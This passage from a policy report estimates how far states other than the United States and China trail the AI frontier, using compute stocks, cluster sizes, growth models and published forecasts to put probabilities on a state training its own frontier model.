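China's record is good evidence that a sevenfold to tenfold national gap in computing power does not by itself keep a state more than a year behind the frontier, but it is much weaker evidence about larger gaps. With a 100-fold gap, a state would probably lag by more than the 22 months the formula predicts, and it might not produce a comparable model at all. A hundredth of the American stock at the end of 2025 was about 144,000 H100e, and a 2026 flagship run would have used all of it for more than four months, leaving nothing for experiments. China has avoided this problem because its total stock, though small beside America's, was larger than OpenAI's fleet.

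China also has advantages that few states share, including many experienced researchers, dozens of competing developers and its own chip industry. A state with the same compute but fewer of these advantages would probably trail by more. American allies might do better in one respect, because they can buy and rent chips that Chinese companies cannot. The Chinese evidence does not show how much that access would help a country without comparable developers.

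The evidence from China is also of little use for predicting what would happen to a state that lost all access to American technology. Blablová and Rahman found in July 2025 that the leading Chinese developers still relied mainly on Nvidia chips, and they have since had smuggled chips, rented compute and American models to learn from. A state that refused to join an agreement on frontier AI might have none of these.

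China is the only case to study, and compute, talent, distillation and efficient methods all changed there over the same few years, so nobody can separate their effects. Chinese developers stayed within 14 months of the frontier from 2023 to 2025 but never held the ECI record, so their success at keeping up is no evidence that a state with a similar shortfall could take the lead.

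## Where states other than the United States and China stand

According to Epoch AI's customs data, states other than the United States and China had roughly 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, but this compute was widely scattered and much of it belonged to American companies. China has both a large stock of chips and developers who know how to use them, while most other states lack at least one of these.

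### Six places compared

Public counts of operating chips are incomplete. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) sorts Nvidia clusters as of 1 July 2026 into deployed, installing and announced, and it covers public supercomputers better than private fleets. For example, it listed Colossus 2 as about 110,000 chips still being installed when Epoch AI had already found at least 440,000 there. Its national figures are therefore minimums. The table counts each chip from Blackwell, the generation Nvidia began selling in volume in 2025, as 2.5 H100e.

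Published estimates of capability lag mainly cover China. For the other places, the last column applies the previous section's formula to the ratio between OpenAI's fleet and the chips one domestic developer might have. OpenAI would have had about 3.5 million H100e in mid-2026 if its fleet was on course to quadruple that year. That is about 100 times the 34,500 H100e of the French developer Mistral, so Mistral's predicted lag is ln 100 ÷ ln 12 = 1.85 years, or 22 months. The formula assumes a team as good as OpenAI's and has not been tested on gaps this large, so the results show only what the chips would allow.

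| Place | Known installed compute | Largest known cluster | Plans | Domestic developer and predicted lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and the European Union | About 1 million H100e in all of Europe | Mistral's Bruno, 34,500 H100e | €8.5 billion site by 2028; up to five EU "gigafactories" (both announced) | Mistral, 22 months |
| United Kingdom | No full count | Isambard-AI, 5,400 H100e (public) | Stargate UK (announced); 720 MW in Northumberland from 2030 (planned) | None near the frontier under British control |
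| United Arab Emirates | Up to 26,000 H100e at Microsoft's sites, partly licensed only | No public count | Stargate UAE, 1.4 GW by 2028; 5 GW in total (announced) | G42, 18 months if it installs every chip it has a licence for |
| India | Public pool of about 18,000 GPUs | E2E Networks, 2,600 H100e (Blackwells only) | Three sites with 5 GW in total (announced) | Sarvam AI, 25 months with the whole pool |
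| South Korea | At least 12,500 H100e | Naver, 10,000 H100e | 260,000 Blackwells, or 650,000 H100e (announced) | Naver, 28 months |
| Africa | Under 3% of the world total | No public count | 3,000 GPUs in South Africa (announced) | Lelapa AI, too small for the formula |

TRG Datacenters' ranking, which probably counted France's planned chips, seems to count South Korea's too. It lists 5.1 million H100e for South Korea, more than Epoch AI's total for all countries outside the United States and China. It also lists 3,000 megawatts of power capacity for South Korea, which matches a single 3-gigawatt project on Europe 2031's list of announcements. Its figure for India, 1.2 million H100e, is about 70 times the public pool.

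### Europe against one American site

In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported that all of Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than the Amazon-Anthropic campus at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's November estimate for that campus is 818,000 H100e. According to Air Street's July figures, Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has about 23,500 H100e, Deutsche Telekom's Munich cluster 25,000 and Mistral's Bruno 34,500, which together is about a tenth of New Carlisle's total.

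Europe has more chips than its best-known sites suggest. Europe 2031 puts its share of world AI compute at roughly 5%, down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025. Five per cent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is 1 million, or about 860,000 using the lower world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Both figures are slightly above New Carlisle's, so a good part of Europe's compute must be in ordinary cloud buildings and small clusters.

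The comparison may soon be out of date. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will have 2 gigawatts of AI capacity by the end of 2026. At the start of that year, the world had about 30 gigawatts for its 20 million H100e, and at that ratio 2 gigawatts would support 1.3 million. Europe would then be well ahead of New Carlisle but still slightly behind Colossus 2, with its 1.475 million H100e.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also found that Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Whether that was still true in July depends on what counts as major. South Korea had 4,000 Blackwell chips at the internet company Naver and about 1,000 at SK Telecom, and Italy has run the public supercomputer Leonardo since 2022. But all these systems are far too small to train a flagship model in 2026. Australia and France both plan gigawatt-scale sites, but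 according to the Carnegie study, these will at best match what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

### France: a capable developer with few chips

Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in 2023, trains its own language models and releases many of them for anyone to download. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Bruno, which went live in mid-2026, has more than eleven times as much compute as those chips.

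If Mistral used all of Bruno for a single nine-month training run, about the longest worth attempting, it could perform roughly 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is slightly more than xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025, but only half of a 2026 flagship run. Better methods would probably make the resulting model stronger than Grok 4. But Mistral would have no chips left at the site for experiments or customers, so its largest run will be smaller unless it rents more compute elsewhere.

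The consultancy Deloitte reports that Mistral, Nvidia, the Emirati investment firm MGX and others plan to build Europe's largest AI data centre by 2028 for €8.5 billion. At Colossus 2's cost per unit of computing power, that would buy about 310,000 H100 equivalents. Even if cheaper chips doubled that number, the site would need sixteen months to complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the size that a LessWrong forecast expects from the leading developers in 2028. The data centre would keep Mistral among the companies competing to follow the frontier, but it is too small to give Mistral the lead.

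The European Union wants to build AI gigafactories, very large computing sites intended partly for "sovereign frontier models". Deloitte reports that €20 billion is to be available for up to five of them. Split equally among five sites, that would buy about 145,000 H100 equivalents each, though private investment could raise the number. If all the money went to one site, it would buy over 700,000. Construction had not started on any gigafactory by June 2026, and a site that opens in 2028 will face much larger rivals than one that opened today.

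The EU's general target is even less demanding. The Future Society, a policy organisation, notes that in 2025 the EU promised to at least triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The target covers all data centres, including those not used for AI. The world's stock of AI compute triples in about fourteen months if it grows 2.5-fold a year, so Europe could meet a similar target for AI and still lose most of its share of the world total. Testimony published by RAND recommends that the EU set its targets as a percentage of that total instead.

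### The United Kingdom: a frontier developer owned abroad

Google DeepMind started in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, but its headquarters are still in London, so many of the people who build frontier models work in Britain. DeepMind's fleet of chips at the end of 2025 was about 1.58 million H100e, most of it presumably in Google's data centres abroad. Isambard-AI, the British government's largest AI supercomputer, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, or about 1/290 of DeepMind's compute.

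Counts of models by country tend to obscure AI development that takes place in one country but is controlled from another. A chart of Epoch AI data in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives the United Kingdom two notable language models in 2025, compared with 104 for the United States and 62 for China. The chart probably assigns the models of London-based Google DeepMind to the United States, which makes sense if the question is who controls them.

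American control can leave allied countries without access to advanced AI models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department ordered a leading developer in June 2026 to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The Future Society identifies them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including businesses and government users in allied countries. Washington could give Google a similar order, and British ministries might then be unable to use a model that British researchers had helped to build.

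The British government could regulate DeepMind's London offices or try to block their sale, but neither would give it Google's chips or the finished models. It has a better chance of recruiting some of DeepMind's researchers. They could found a British developer with experience that few other countries can offer, though they would have to leave Google's software, data and chips behind.

British-owned chips aren't necessarily available for British use either. Nscale, a London cloud company, has committed 200,000 Blackwells to Microsoft, according to Air Street. These amount to about 500,000 H100e, more than twice what a 2026 flagship run needs, and they count as usable compute for the United States for as long as the contract lasts. Stargate UK, a planned series of sites for OpenAI, would differ in who operates the chips. According to the Carnegie study, data centres run by OpenAI's cloud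 partners in Britain are likely to remain largely foreign-operated.

### The Emirates: large sites without a frontier developer

The United Arab Emirates has money and can build quickly. Europe 2031 lists 5 gigawatts of announced capacity there, more than double Europe's expected total for the end of 2026. The first 1.4 gigawatts of Stargate UAE could hold around 1.3 million H100e if they used the same chips as OpenAI's site in Texas. Most of this compute is for American companies. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the country and had American licences for another 60,400. Together these equal about 26,000 H100e.

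A smaller amount is Emirati-owned. In the same month, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Blackwells to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group with close ties to the state. If G42 receives and installs them all, it will have about 87,500 H100e, two and a half times as much as Mistral's Bruno. The formula therefore predicts a shorter lag for the Emirates than for France, although Mistral has the stronger record in language models.

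Chip counts don't measure how efficiently developers use the chips, and the difference can be large. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 4.5 times as much as Meta's Llama 2 70B of the same year. Yet Falcon scored only slightly higher on MMLU, a common multiple-choice test. The institute could pay for a run that was very large for the time, but Meta got far more out of each unit of compute. This compares only one pair of models, and the Emirates has had three years since then to hire and learn.

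Hosting data centres in the Gulf has also become riskier. An Iranian drone struck an Amazon data centre during the 2026 war, and Iran's military publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million per $100 million of cover. If American companies moved their next sites elsewhere, the UAE would lose much of its hosted compute even without a dispute with Washington.

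### India and South Korea: buying chips with public money

According to Brookings, India's government decides who may use its public pool of about 18,000 GPUs and at what price. If every chip in the pool matched an H100, training a 2026 flagship model would take the whole pool almost three years. But the pool is meant to give many users some compute, and it is a reasonable size for that.

The Indian government has also tried to favour one developer, the Bangalore start-up Sarvam AI. In 2025 it chose Sarvam to build a national language model and allotted it 4,096 H100s for six months. In eight-bit precision at 40% of peak speed, these chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, a twenty-fifth of a 2026 flagship training run. Sarvam could train a useful model for Indian languages with that, but it would need many times as much compute, and for longer, to compete with the best general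 models.

South Korea's plan is much larger. Its 260,000 Blackwells would provide about 650,000 H100e, slightly more than SpaceXAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Air Street still counted the programme as an announcement in July 2026. Under the plan Nvidia presented in October 2025, the government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver would each buy 50,000 to 60,000 chips. Hyundai wants its share for cars and robots, and Samsung wants much of its share for chip factories, so only part of the total will train language models.

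South Korea has more developers than its installed compute would suggest. MUFG's chart lists nine notable language models from the country in 2025, compared with six from Europe. "Notable" is a much lower standard than "frontier", but the count suggests that several Korean teams can complete a serious training run. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to develop national models and planned to drop the weaker ones in stages. This lets the government see results before it concentrates its chips on a winner.

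Electricity supply may delay the programme. The chips would need about 520 megawatts for the hardware alone, assuming the efficiency of OpenAI's Texas site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that more than half of South Korea's power upgrade projects have run late in recent years, and that one major transmission line is eight years behind its original 2019 date. However, South Korea is unusually well placed to get chips because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the scarce memory that Nvidia needs, while India has no comparable product to bargain with.

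### Africa: almost no compute

Africa and Latin America together have 3% of global AI compute, according to Brookings. In 2025, Cassava Technologies announced one of the larger African plans, which is to install Nvidia chips in several countries, beginning with 3,000 in South Africa. If each chip matched an H100, those 3,000 would take almost seventeen years to complete a 2026 flagship training run.

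African developers have therefore chosen other goals. InkubaLM, from the South African start-up Lelapa AI, handles Swahili, isiXhosa, Yoruba, Hausa and Zulu. It has 0.4 billion parameters, and Llama 2 70B has 175 times as many, so people can run InkubaLM on cheap equipment. Brookings describes small models like this as an efficient response to local needs, but building them gives a team little practice with the problems of training a frontier model, such as keeping tens of thousands of chips working together.

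Many African countries lack more than chips. Brookings reports that only 9% of people aged 15 to 24 in fifteen African countries have basic computer skills. Liu and Turobov find that companies in many African countries take part in only one or two of the fourteen layers of the AI supply chain. Lokshin stresses the high cost of borrowing. A gift of 200,000 H100e would solve only the chip shortage, and the recipient might do best to rent most of the chips out.

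A state with almost no compute can still have an advanced model under its own control if someone else publishes one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of one server with eight recent Nvidia chips. A government could download the model, adapt it and run it without permission. By that standard, its capability lag would be the same as Kimi K3's, which was about five to seven months at release. But it couldn't train a successor, and its lag would grow if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states could gain control over how models run, but only a handful could train models at the leaders' pace.

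### What turns compute into a model

The Emirati and British cases both suggest that a capable team matters. Stanford HAI gives a more recent American example, OLMo 3.1 Think, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. The model achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its developers carefully selected and cleaned the training data. It doesn't match Grok 4 in everything, and parameters are not the same as training compute. Still, a good team can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Falcon 180B suggests that a less experienced team with plenty of chips can waste some of their computing power.

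A state trying to build frontier AI has to fund it for years, even after a failed training run. If training costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, a final training run that costs $1 billion in 2026 will cost about $14 billion in 2029, so a one-off grant pays for only one generation of models. American developers can raise more from customers and investors as their models improve. A state's developer will probably have few customers until its models are close to the best, so its government must be willing to increase the budget every year despite little return.

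Public programmes also tend to spread chips widely. The table shows how long a 2026 flagship training run would take if each programme gave all its chips to one developer or divided them among five. The gigafactory estimates are based on the cost of Colossus 2.

| Programme | Total compute | One developer | Five equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories (announced) | 720,000 H100e | 25 days | 4 months |
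| South Korea's programme (announced) | 650,000 H100e | 4 weeks | 5 months |
| India's public pool (operating) | 18,000 H100e | 3 years | 14 years |

In either of the two large programmes, dividing the chips among several developers would still allow a run of this size, but it would leave too few chips for research, which at OpenAI takes four times as much compute as the final run. With all 650,000 H100e, one Korean developer could train a flagship model on 200,000 and keep 450,000 for experiments. If five developers had 130,000 each, each would have to stop nearly all its other work for five months to train such a model. The comparison also overstates both programmes' position, because the frontier will have advanced by the time their chips are running.

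Dividing a state's chips among many applicants supports universities and industry, avoids the risk of committing them all to the wrong company, and is easier to defend politically. But a government that wants a frontier model has to concentrate its chips and turn down most applicants.

### Pooling among states

In theory, the combined computing power of every state except the United States and China would be large. If these states' own companies hold 19% to 44% of the chips, the range Richardson and colleagues found for AI data-centre projects by value, they had 0.7 to 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 1.7 million, which would be 1 to 2.5 times as much. That is a smaller gap than the one between a leading American developer and its Chinese counterpart, which is about 3.5 times.

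No government could gather all those chips, since banks, carmakers, universities and cloud customers are using them. If a tenth were available, the pool would have 70,000 to 160,000 H100e and the gap would be 11- to 25-fold. The formula then predicts a lag of about 12 to 16 months, compared with 22 months for Mistral alone. Pooling could bring a group of middle powers closer to the frontier, but they would need new chips to reach it.

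The alternative scenario in Europe 2031 is more ambitious. European countries decide in 2026 to raise their share of world AI compute to 15% by 2031 and to build wherever the best sites and grid connections are. World capacity would then be about 370 gigawatts, so Europe would have 56 gigawatts instead of the 21 it is on course for. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of hardware power, the additional capacity would cost more than $1 trillion, about fifty times the budget for the gigafactories.

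The American share in this scenario would be around 60%, four times Europe's. Europe 2031 expects compute to be growing only 1.25-fold a year by then. If efficiency is still growing threefold a year, a fourfold gap implies a lag of about a year. The scenario also relies on making Europe more attractive to American AI companies. Whatever they build there would add to Europe's hosted compute, but European developers would have to rent it.

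Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose an alliance of democracies that includes the United States. Members would approve each other's data-centre projects quickly, coordinate industrial policy on weak points such as critical minerals, and share research on safety and security. This would help allies attract data centres and perhaps obtain chips. But it would not give them a say in what OpenAI or Google trains, so an ally's chance of having its own frontier developer might hardly change.

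Its members might gain bargaining power instead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare compute to oil and suggest that even a single-digit share of world supply could matter if the countries hosting it could credibly threaten to switch it off. The comparison is weaker while the supply of compute grows so fast. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, new chips would replace a 5% loss in about three weeks. The threat would be more serious for a developer that had placed much of its compute in those countries.

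States that pool their compute to train their own model have to agree on who controls the project. The largest site must be in one country, whose government could cut the power or seize the chips. One developer must get most of the compute, so taxpayers in Warsaw or Madrid might be paying for a company in Paris. Members could each demand a site, as the plan for up to five gigafactories partly allows, but they would then lose the concentration of compute that was the reason for pooling. Requiring unanimous decisions would protect small members but slow the project, in an industry where a flagship training run takes three months.

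Members must also agree on who holds the finished model. If every member receives a copy, each can keep using it after a quarrel, but the model can be stolen from more places and no member can take back another's copy. If one site holds the only copy, the other members depend on its host much as they now depend on the United States. Brookings describes how the South African Centre for High Performance Computing allocates access to institutions across southern Africa. This arrangement avoids these disputes because it only gives researchers time on a shared machine, so nobody has to agree on a single model.

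States that pool their resources would still need American chips. The Future Society points out that Washington withdrew a general rule on chip exports in May 2025 and has since been free to set access through separate deals and individual licences. A group of states could negotiate better terms than its members could alone, especially if it included South Korea, which makes memory chips, or the Netherlands, home of the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. But if the group relied on a single large project, Washington could deny it chips by refusing one licence.

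## Turning a compute gap into a probability

A state with a hundredth of the leader's compute will probably not build a frontier model, but "probably not" could mean a chance of 10% or 0.1%. A government deciding what to ask for in return for holding back needs to know which is closer. It can estimate the chance by counting past successes, modeling how its compute might grow, or asking experts, but every estimate depends on what counts as success.

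### Defining the event

A forecast needs an event defined clearly enough that people who disagree about its likelihood can later agree on whether it happened. The event could be that, by 30 June 2030, a developer under the state's control has trained a model whose score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at least equals the record from twelve months earlier. The probability depends on every part of this definition.

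The choice of index matters because models rank differently on different tests, and a government that picks the index after seeing the results can often find one that makes it look better. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in October Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was five to seven months behind on the ECI when it was released in July.

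The forecast also needs a test of state control. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which describes a forecasting workshop run by the think tank IAPS, calls a project government-led only if the government decides whether to start and stop training and acquires the finished model. That is too strict for most states, whose developers are private companies. A looser test is whether the state could keep the developer, its chips and its model if a foreign government objected. By this test, France would probably control Mistral as long as the company trains its models in France, but the United Kingdom would not control Google DeepMind.

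The word "trained" rules out a state that only downloads Kimi K3 and adapts it.

### Published forecasts

Few people have published odds for an event like this. The closest questions about laboratories are *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) and *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), both on the forecasting site Metaculus. Another Metaculus question, *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023), concerns China's lag in the size of training runs. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) uses a fixed threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, and the Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives the crowd's view in December 2025.

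| Question | Forecasters | Crowd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab in a non-democracy before 2026? | 43 | 85% | Yes, September 2023 |
| Frontier lab in China before 2026? | 136 | 83% | Yes, May 2024 |
| Months between the first Western and first Chinese model of 10²⁶ FLOP? | 14 | 11.6 | – |
| American model of 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027? | – | 81% | – |
| Non-American model of 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027? | – | 55% | – |

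The 55% is the probability of a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, not of matching the frontier. If flagship runs reached 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 and keep growing fivefold a year, a 10²⁷ FLOP run in mid-2027 would be less than a sixth the size of the largest. The figure also covers every country except the United States, and China presumably accounts for most of it. Nobody is updating the forecast any more, because the RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed and left only an archive.

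The question about non-democracies shows how easily a state can succeed under a generous definition. It resolved on 6 September 2023, the day the Emirati model Falcon 180B came out. A commenter on another forecasting question, *By 2028, which country other than USA/China will be most important*, also credits the Emirates with the first frontier model from outside the United States under Metaculus' rules. The Emirates therefore met one published definition with a model little better than one Meta was offering for free. Yet Woodward and Rogoyski concluded in August 2026 that no state except the United States and China was credibly on a path to independent frontier capability.

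### Counting past successes

There are no published odds to rely on, so the obvious starting point is how often states have succeeded before. Epoch AI's lists of models are the main record, and several researchers have sorted the models by country. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on industrial policy, counts 164 "frontier" models in 2025. Stanford HAI counts "notable" models, which Epoch AI selects for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or frequent citation. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Center for a New American Security ranking of foundation models.

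| Standard | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held the ECI record, 2023–2025 | All | None | None |
| Among the 50 top-ranked foundation models | All 50, with China | All 50, with the United States | None |
| "Notable" model, 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France and the United Kingdom 1 each |
| "Frontier" model in *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025 | 68 | 79 | 17 |

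The other countries' share ranges from 0% to 10%. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, at which their share would be even larger. A run of that size costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and uses about 1/13,000 of the compute of a 2026 flagship run. The counts can also overstate small countries' output, because Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where at least one of its authors works.

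A statistician with enough successes would use them to estimate how the chance of success rises with compute. The usual tool is a logistic regression, which fits

log-odds of success = a + b × ln(compute)

and finds the values of a and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. The method breaks down here because nearly all the successes lie in two countries, which also have the most compute. At the end of 2025 the United States had about 14 million H100e and China about 2 million, while all of Europe had about 1 million. Any cut-off between China's stock and the next-largest country's therefore divides successes from failures perfectly. A steeper curve always fits such data better, so the best estimate of b is infinite. Statisticians call this complete separation.

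The fitted curve then assigns no chance of success to a country below the cut-off and certain success to a country above it. It shows only that the cut-off lies somewhere between the two stocks. Methods that penalise steep curves give a finite estimate, but the penalty largely determines that estimate. No method could separate the effect of compute from the effects of other things the United States and China share, such as large home markets, plentiful capital and many researchers.

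The compute data also understate how often large training runs fail. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. But that total includes only notable models whose compute someone could estimate, so a state that spent heavily on a bad model may not appear at all.

### What zero successes can show

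A record with no successes still limits how high the chance of success could plausibly be. Suppose that 30 countries other than the United States and China could have tried for four years and that none succeeded. If each country had the same yearly chance p, independently of the others, the probability of failure in all 120 country-years would be (1 − p)¹²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/120, or 2.5%. Any higher yearly chance would make 120 failures less than 5% likely, so 2.5% is the 95% upper bound. This corresponds to a chance of nearly 10% that a given country succeeds within four years.

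The upper bound is higher than a best guess would be. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance at 1/122, or 0.8%, a year and 3% over four years. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Because the record contains no real successes, the estimate depends mostly on the imaginary one.

The estimate also depends on counting successes correctly. If success means holding the ECI record, the strictest standard, zero is a safe count at least through 2025. For a twelve-month standard, somebody would have to check every Mistral, Falcon and Korean model against the index. A single success in 120 country-years would raise the upper bound from 2.5% to about 4%.

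A more serious problem is that country-years are not independent. A country that had too few chips in 2024 almost certainly had too few in 2025, so the second failure adds little information. Failures are also correlated across countries, because they buy from the same few suppliers and one American rule can restrict dozens of them at once. If the 120 country-years contain only as much information as 30 independent ones, the upper bound rises to nearly 10% a year, or a third over four years.

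Most of the 30 countries never tried to build frontier AI, so their lack of success is weak evidence about a state that spends tens of billions of dollars on it. If five countries made a serious attempt for three years each, the relevant record has 15 country-years, and the upper bound on the chance of success is 18% a year. Past frequency can rule out a high chance for a typical state, but it can hardly distinguish between 0.5% and 10% for a state that makes a serious attempt.

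### A chain of two probabilities

A second approach splits the event into steps that are easier to judge:

P(success) = P(enough compute) × P(success given enough compute)

The growth rates used earlier for China suggest that a developer with a tenth of the leader's fleet should trail by about 11 months, and one with three tenths by about six. A tenth is therefore a reasonable threshold for staying within a year of the frontier, and three tenths for staying within about six months.

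To estimate the chance of reaching either threshold, take the state's share of the leader's fleet, counting only compute that one of its developers can use. Let the state's compute grow by a factor h each year and the leader's by a factor g. Each year also brings surprises, such as a cancelled data centre or an unexpected export licence. These tend to multiply a share, so it is natural to model its logarithm as normally distributed. After t years,

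mean of ln(share) = ln(share today) + t × ln(h ÷ g)

standard deviation of ln(share) = s × √t

where s is the yearly spread. The square root appears because independent good and bad years partly cancel out.

The inputs in this example are illustrative. The state starts with 1% of the leader's fleet and grows fourfold a year. The leader grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for the world's stock since 2022. The yearly spread is 0.8, so a typical surprise multiplies or divides the state's share by about 2.2.

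After four years the mean of ln(share) is −4.61 + 4 × 0.19 = −3.84, which corresponds to a share of 2.2%, and the standard deviation is 0.8 × √4 = 1.6. The logarithm of a tenth of the leader's fleet is −2.30, which is 1.53, or 0.96 standard deviations, above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding that level is about 17%. Three tenths is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a chance of about 5%.

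If a state with enough compute had a 20% chance of success, its overall chance would be about 3.4% with the one-tenth threshold and 1% with the three-tenths threshold. The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Chance of a tenth | Chance of three tenths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 5% |
| Yearly spread of 0.5 | 6% | 0.4% |
| Leader grows 2.5-fold a year | 40% | 17% |
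| Leader grows 4-fold a year | 8% | 1.7% |
| State starts at 0.5% | 8% | 1.9% |
| State starts at 2% | 30% | 11% |
| Two years instead of four | 5% | 0.4% |

The 2.5-fold growth rate comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Only the ratio between the leader's growth rate and the state's enters the formula, so the 40% is realistic only if the leader slows down and the state doesn't. A general slowdown in chip supply would probably slow both. The fourfold case is closer to 2026, when outside forecasts had OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupling their fleets.

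There is little evidence about the yearly spread. Europe 2031 expects Europe's share of world AI compute to rise from about 5% to 8% in 2028 and then fall back to just above 5% by 2031, which implies a yearly spread of only about 0.3. But a single developer's position can vary more than a continent's share, which averages over many projects. The Bruno cluster, for example, transformed Mistral's position. Shares can also collapse. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that Britain, Germany and Japan, long among the leading owners of supercomputers, now have marginal roles in AI.

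The model simplifies in ways that push the answer in both directions:

- It gives the share at the end of the fourth year. The chance of touching a tenth at some moment before then is about 28%, but a fleet that shrinks back below the threshold may not last long enough for the research behind a frontier model.
- It treats surprises as independent from year to year. If one lucky or unlucky break lasted all four years, the standard deviation would be 3.2 and the chance of a tenth would be 32%.
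- It gives the state a 0.8% chance of overtaking the leader altogether. A state could hardly go from 1% of OpenAI's fleet to more than 100% in four years when chipmakers have sold much of their output in advance, so the curve probably puts too much weight on extreme success.

### The chance of success given compute

The 20% is a guess. Several Chinese companies have stayed within a year of the frontier with a fraction of the American leaders' compute, which suggests a higher figure for a state with a comparable pool of researchers. Falcon 180B suggests a lower figure for a state without such a pool. Woodward and Rogoyski say research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model, and add that money alone doesn't buy the know-how the leading laboratories have accumulated.

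Newcomers sometimes reach the frontier. In late 2025, the crowd estimate on dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred's *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (2023) was six laboratories worldwide. On a related Metaculus question, 33 forecasters gave an 86% chance that, before 2030, no more than three new laboratories would be among the leaders within two years of their founding. American founders have the easiest access to money and chips, so this forecast implies very few newcomers elsewhere.

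The second probability must be the chance of success in futures where the state has obtained enough compute. A state that goes from 1% to 10% of the leader's fleet has probably also attracted customers, investors and researchers, who all help it train a good model. Its chance of success is therefore higher than that of a state that was given the same chips, and multiplying by the lower figure would understate the result.

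The chain also leaves out success without enough compute, for example through a more efficient method or by learning from other developers' models. The complete formula is

P(success) = P(enough) × P(success given enough) + P(not enough) × P(success given not enough)

In the main example, the first term is 3.4%. If a state that misses the threshold still had a 1% chance, the second term would add 0.8 percentage points. With a spread of 0.5 and the three-tenths threshold, the first term is less than 0.1%, and the second would make up nearly all of the total. The smaller a state's chance of getting enough compute, the more its odds depend on a shortcut that the compute figures can't measure.

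### France and the Emirates

France and the United Arab Emirates, for example, differ in both steps of the chain. The starting shares in the table are each national developer's chip count divided by the 3.5 million H100e that OpenAI would have had in mid-2026. The growth rates, the spread and the chances of success given compute are illustrative.

| | France (Mistral) | United Arab Emirates (G42) |
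|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's fleet, mid-2026 | 1% | 2.5%, if G42 installs every licensed chip |
| Yearly growth of the state's developer | 3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Yearly growth of the leader | 3.3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Yearly spread | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a tenth by mid-2030 | 5% | 19% |
| Chance of success given a tenth | 40% | 10% |
| **Overall chance** | **1.9%** | **1.9%** |

Mistral's growth rate is based on its plans. If Mistral had the whole of the site planned for 2028 to itself, that site and Bruno would together multiply its compute by 2.5 to 3.3 a year until the end of 2028. The Emirati rate assumes that G42 keeps pace with the leader. G42 is unlikely to fall behind for lack of money, since Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it might fall behind because it needs American licences.

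The Emirates and France have the same overall chance for opposite reasons. If the Emirates doubled its chance of success given the necessary compute, perhaps by hiring an experienced team, its overall chance would double to 3.9%. France would gain more from additional chips. If Mistral's compute grew fourfold a year instead of threefold, France's overall chance would rise from 1.9% to 6.8%.

The estimates also react differently to the same change in assumptions:

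| Change | France | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Yearly spread of 0.5 | 0.15% | 0.8% |
| Leader grows 4-fold a year | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| State's developer grows 4-fold a year | 6.8% | 3.5% |

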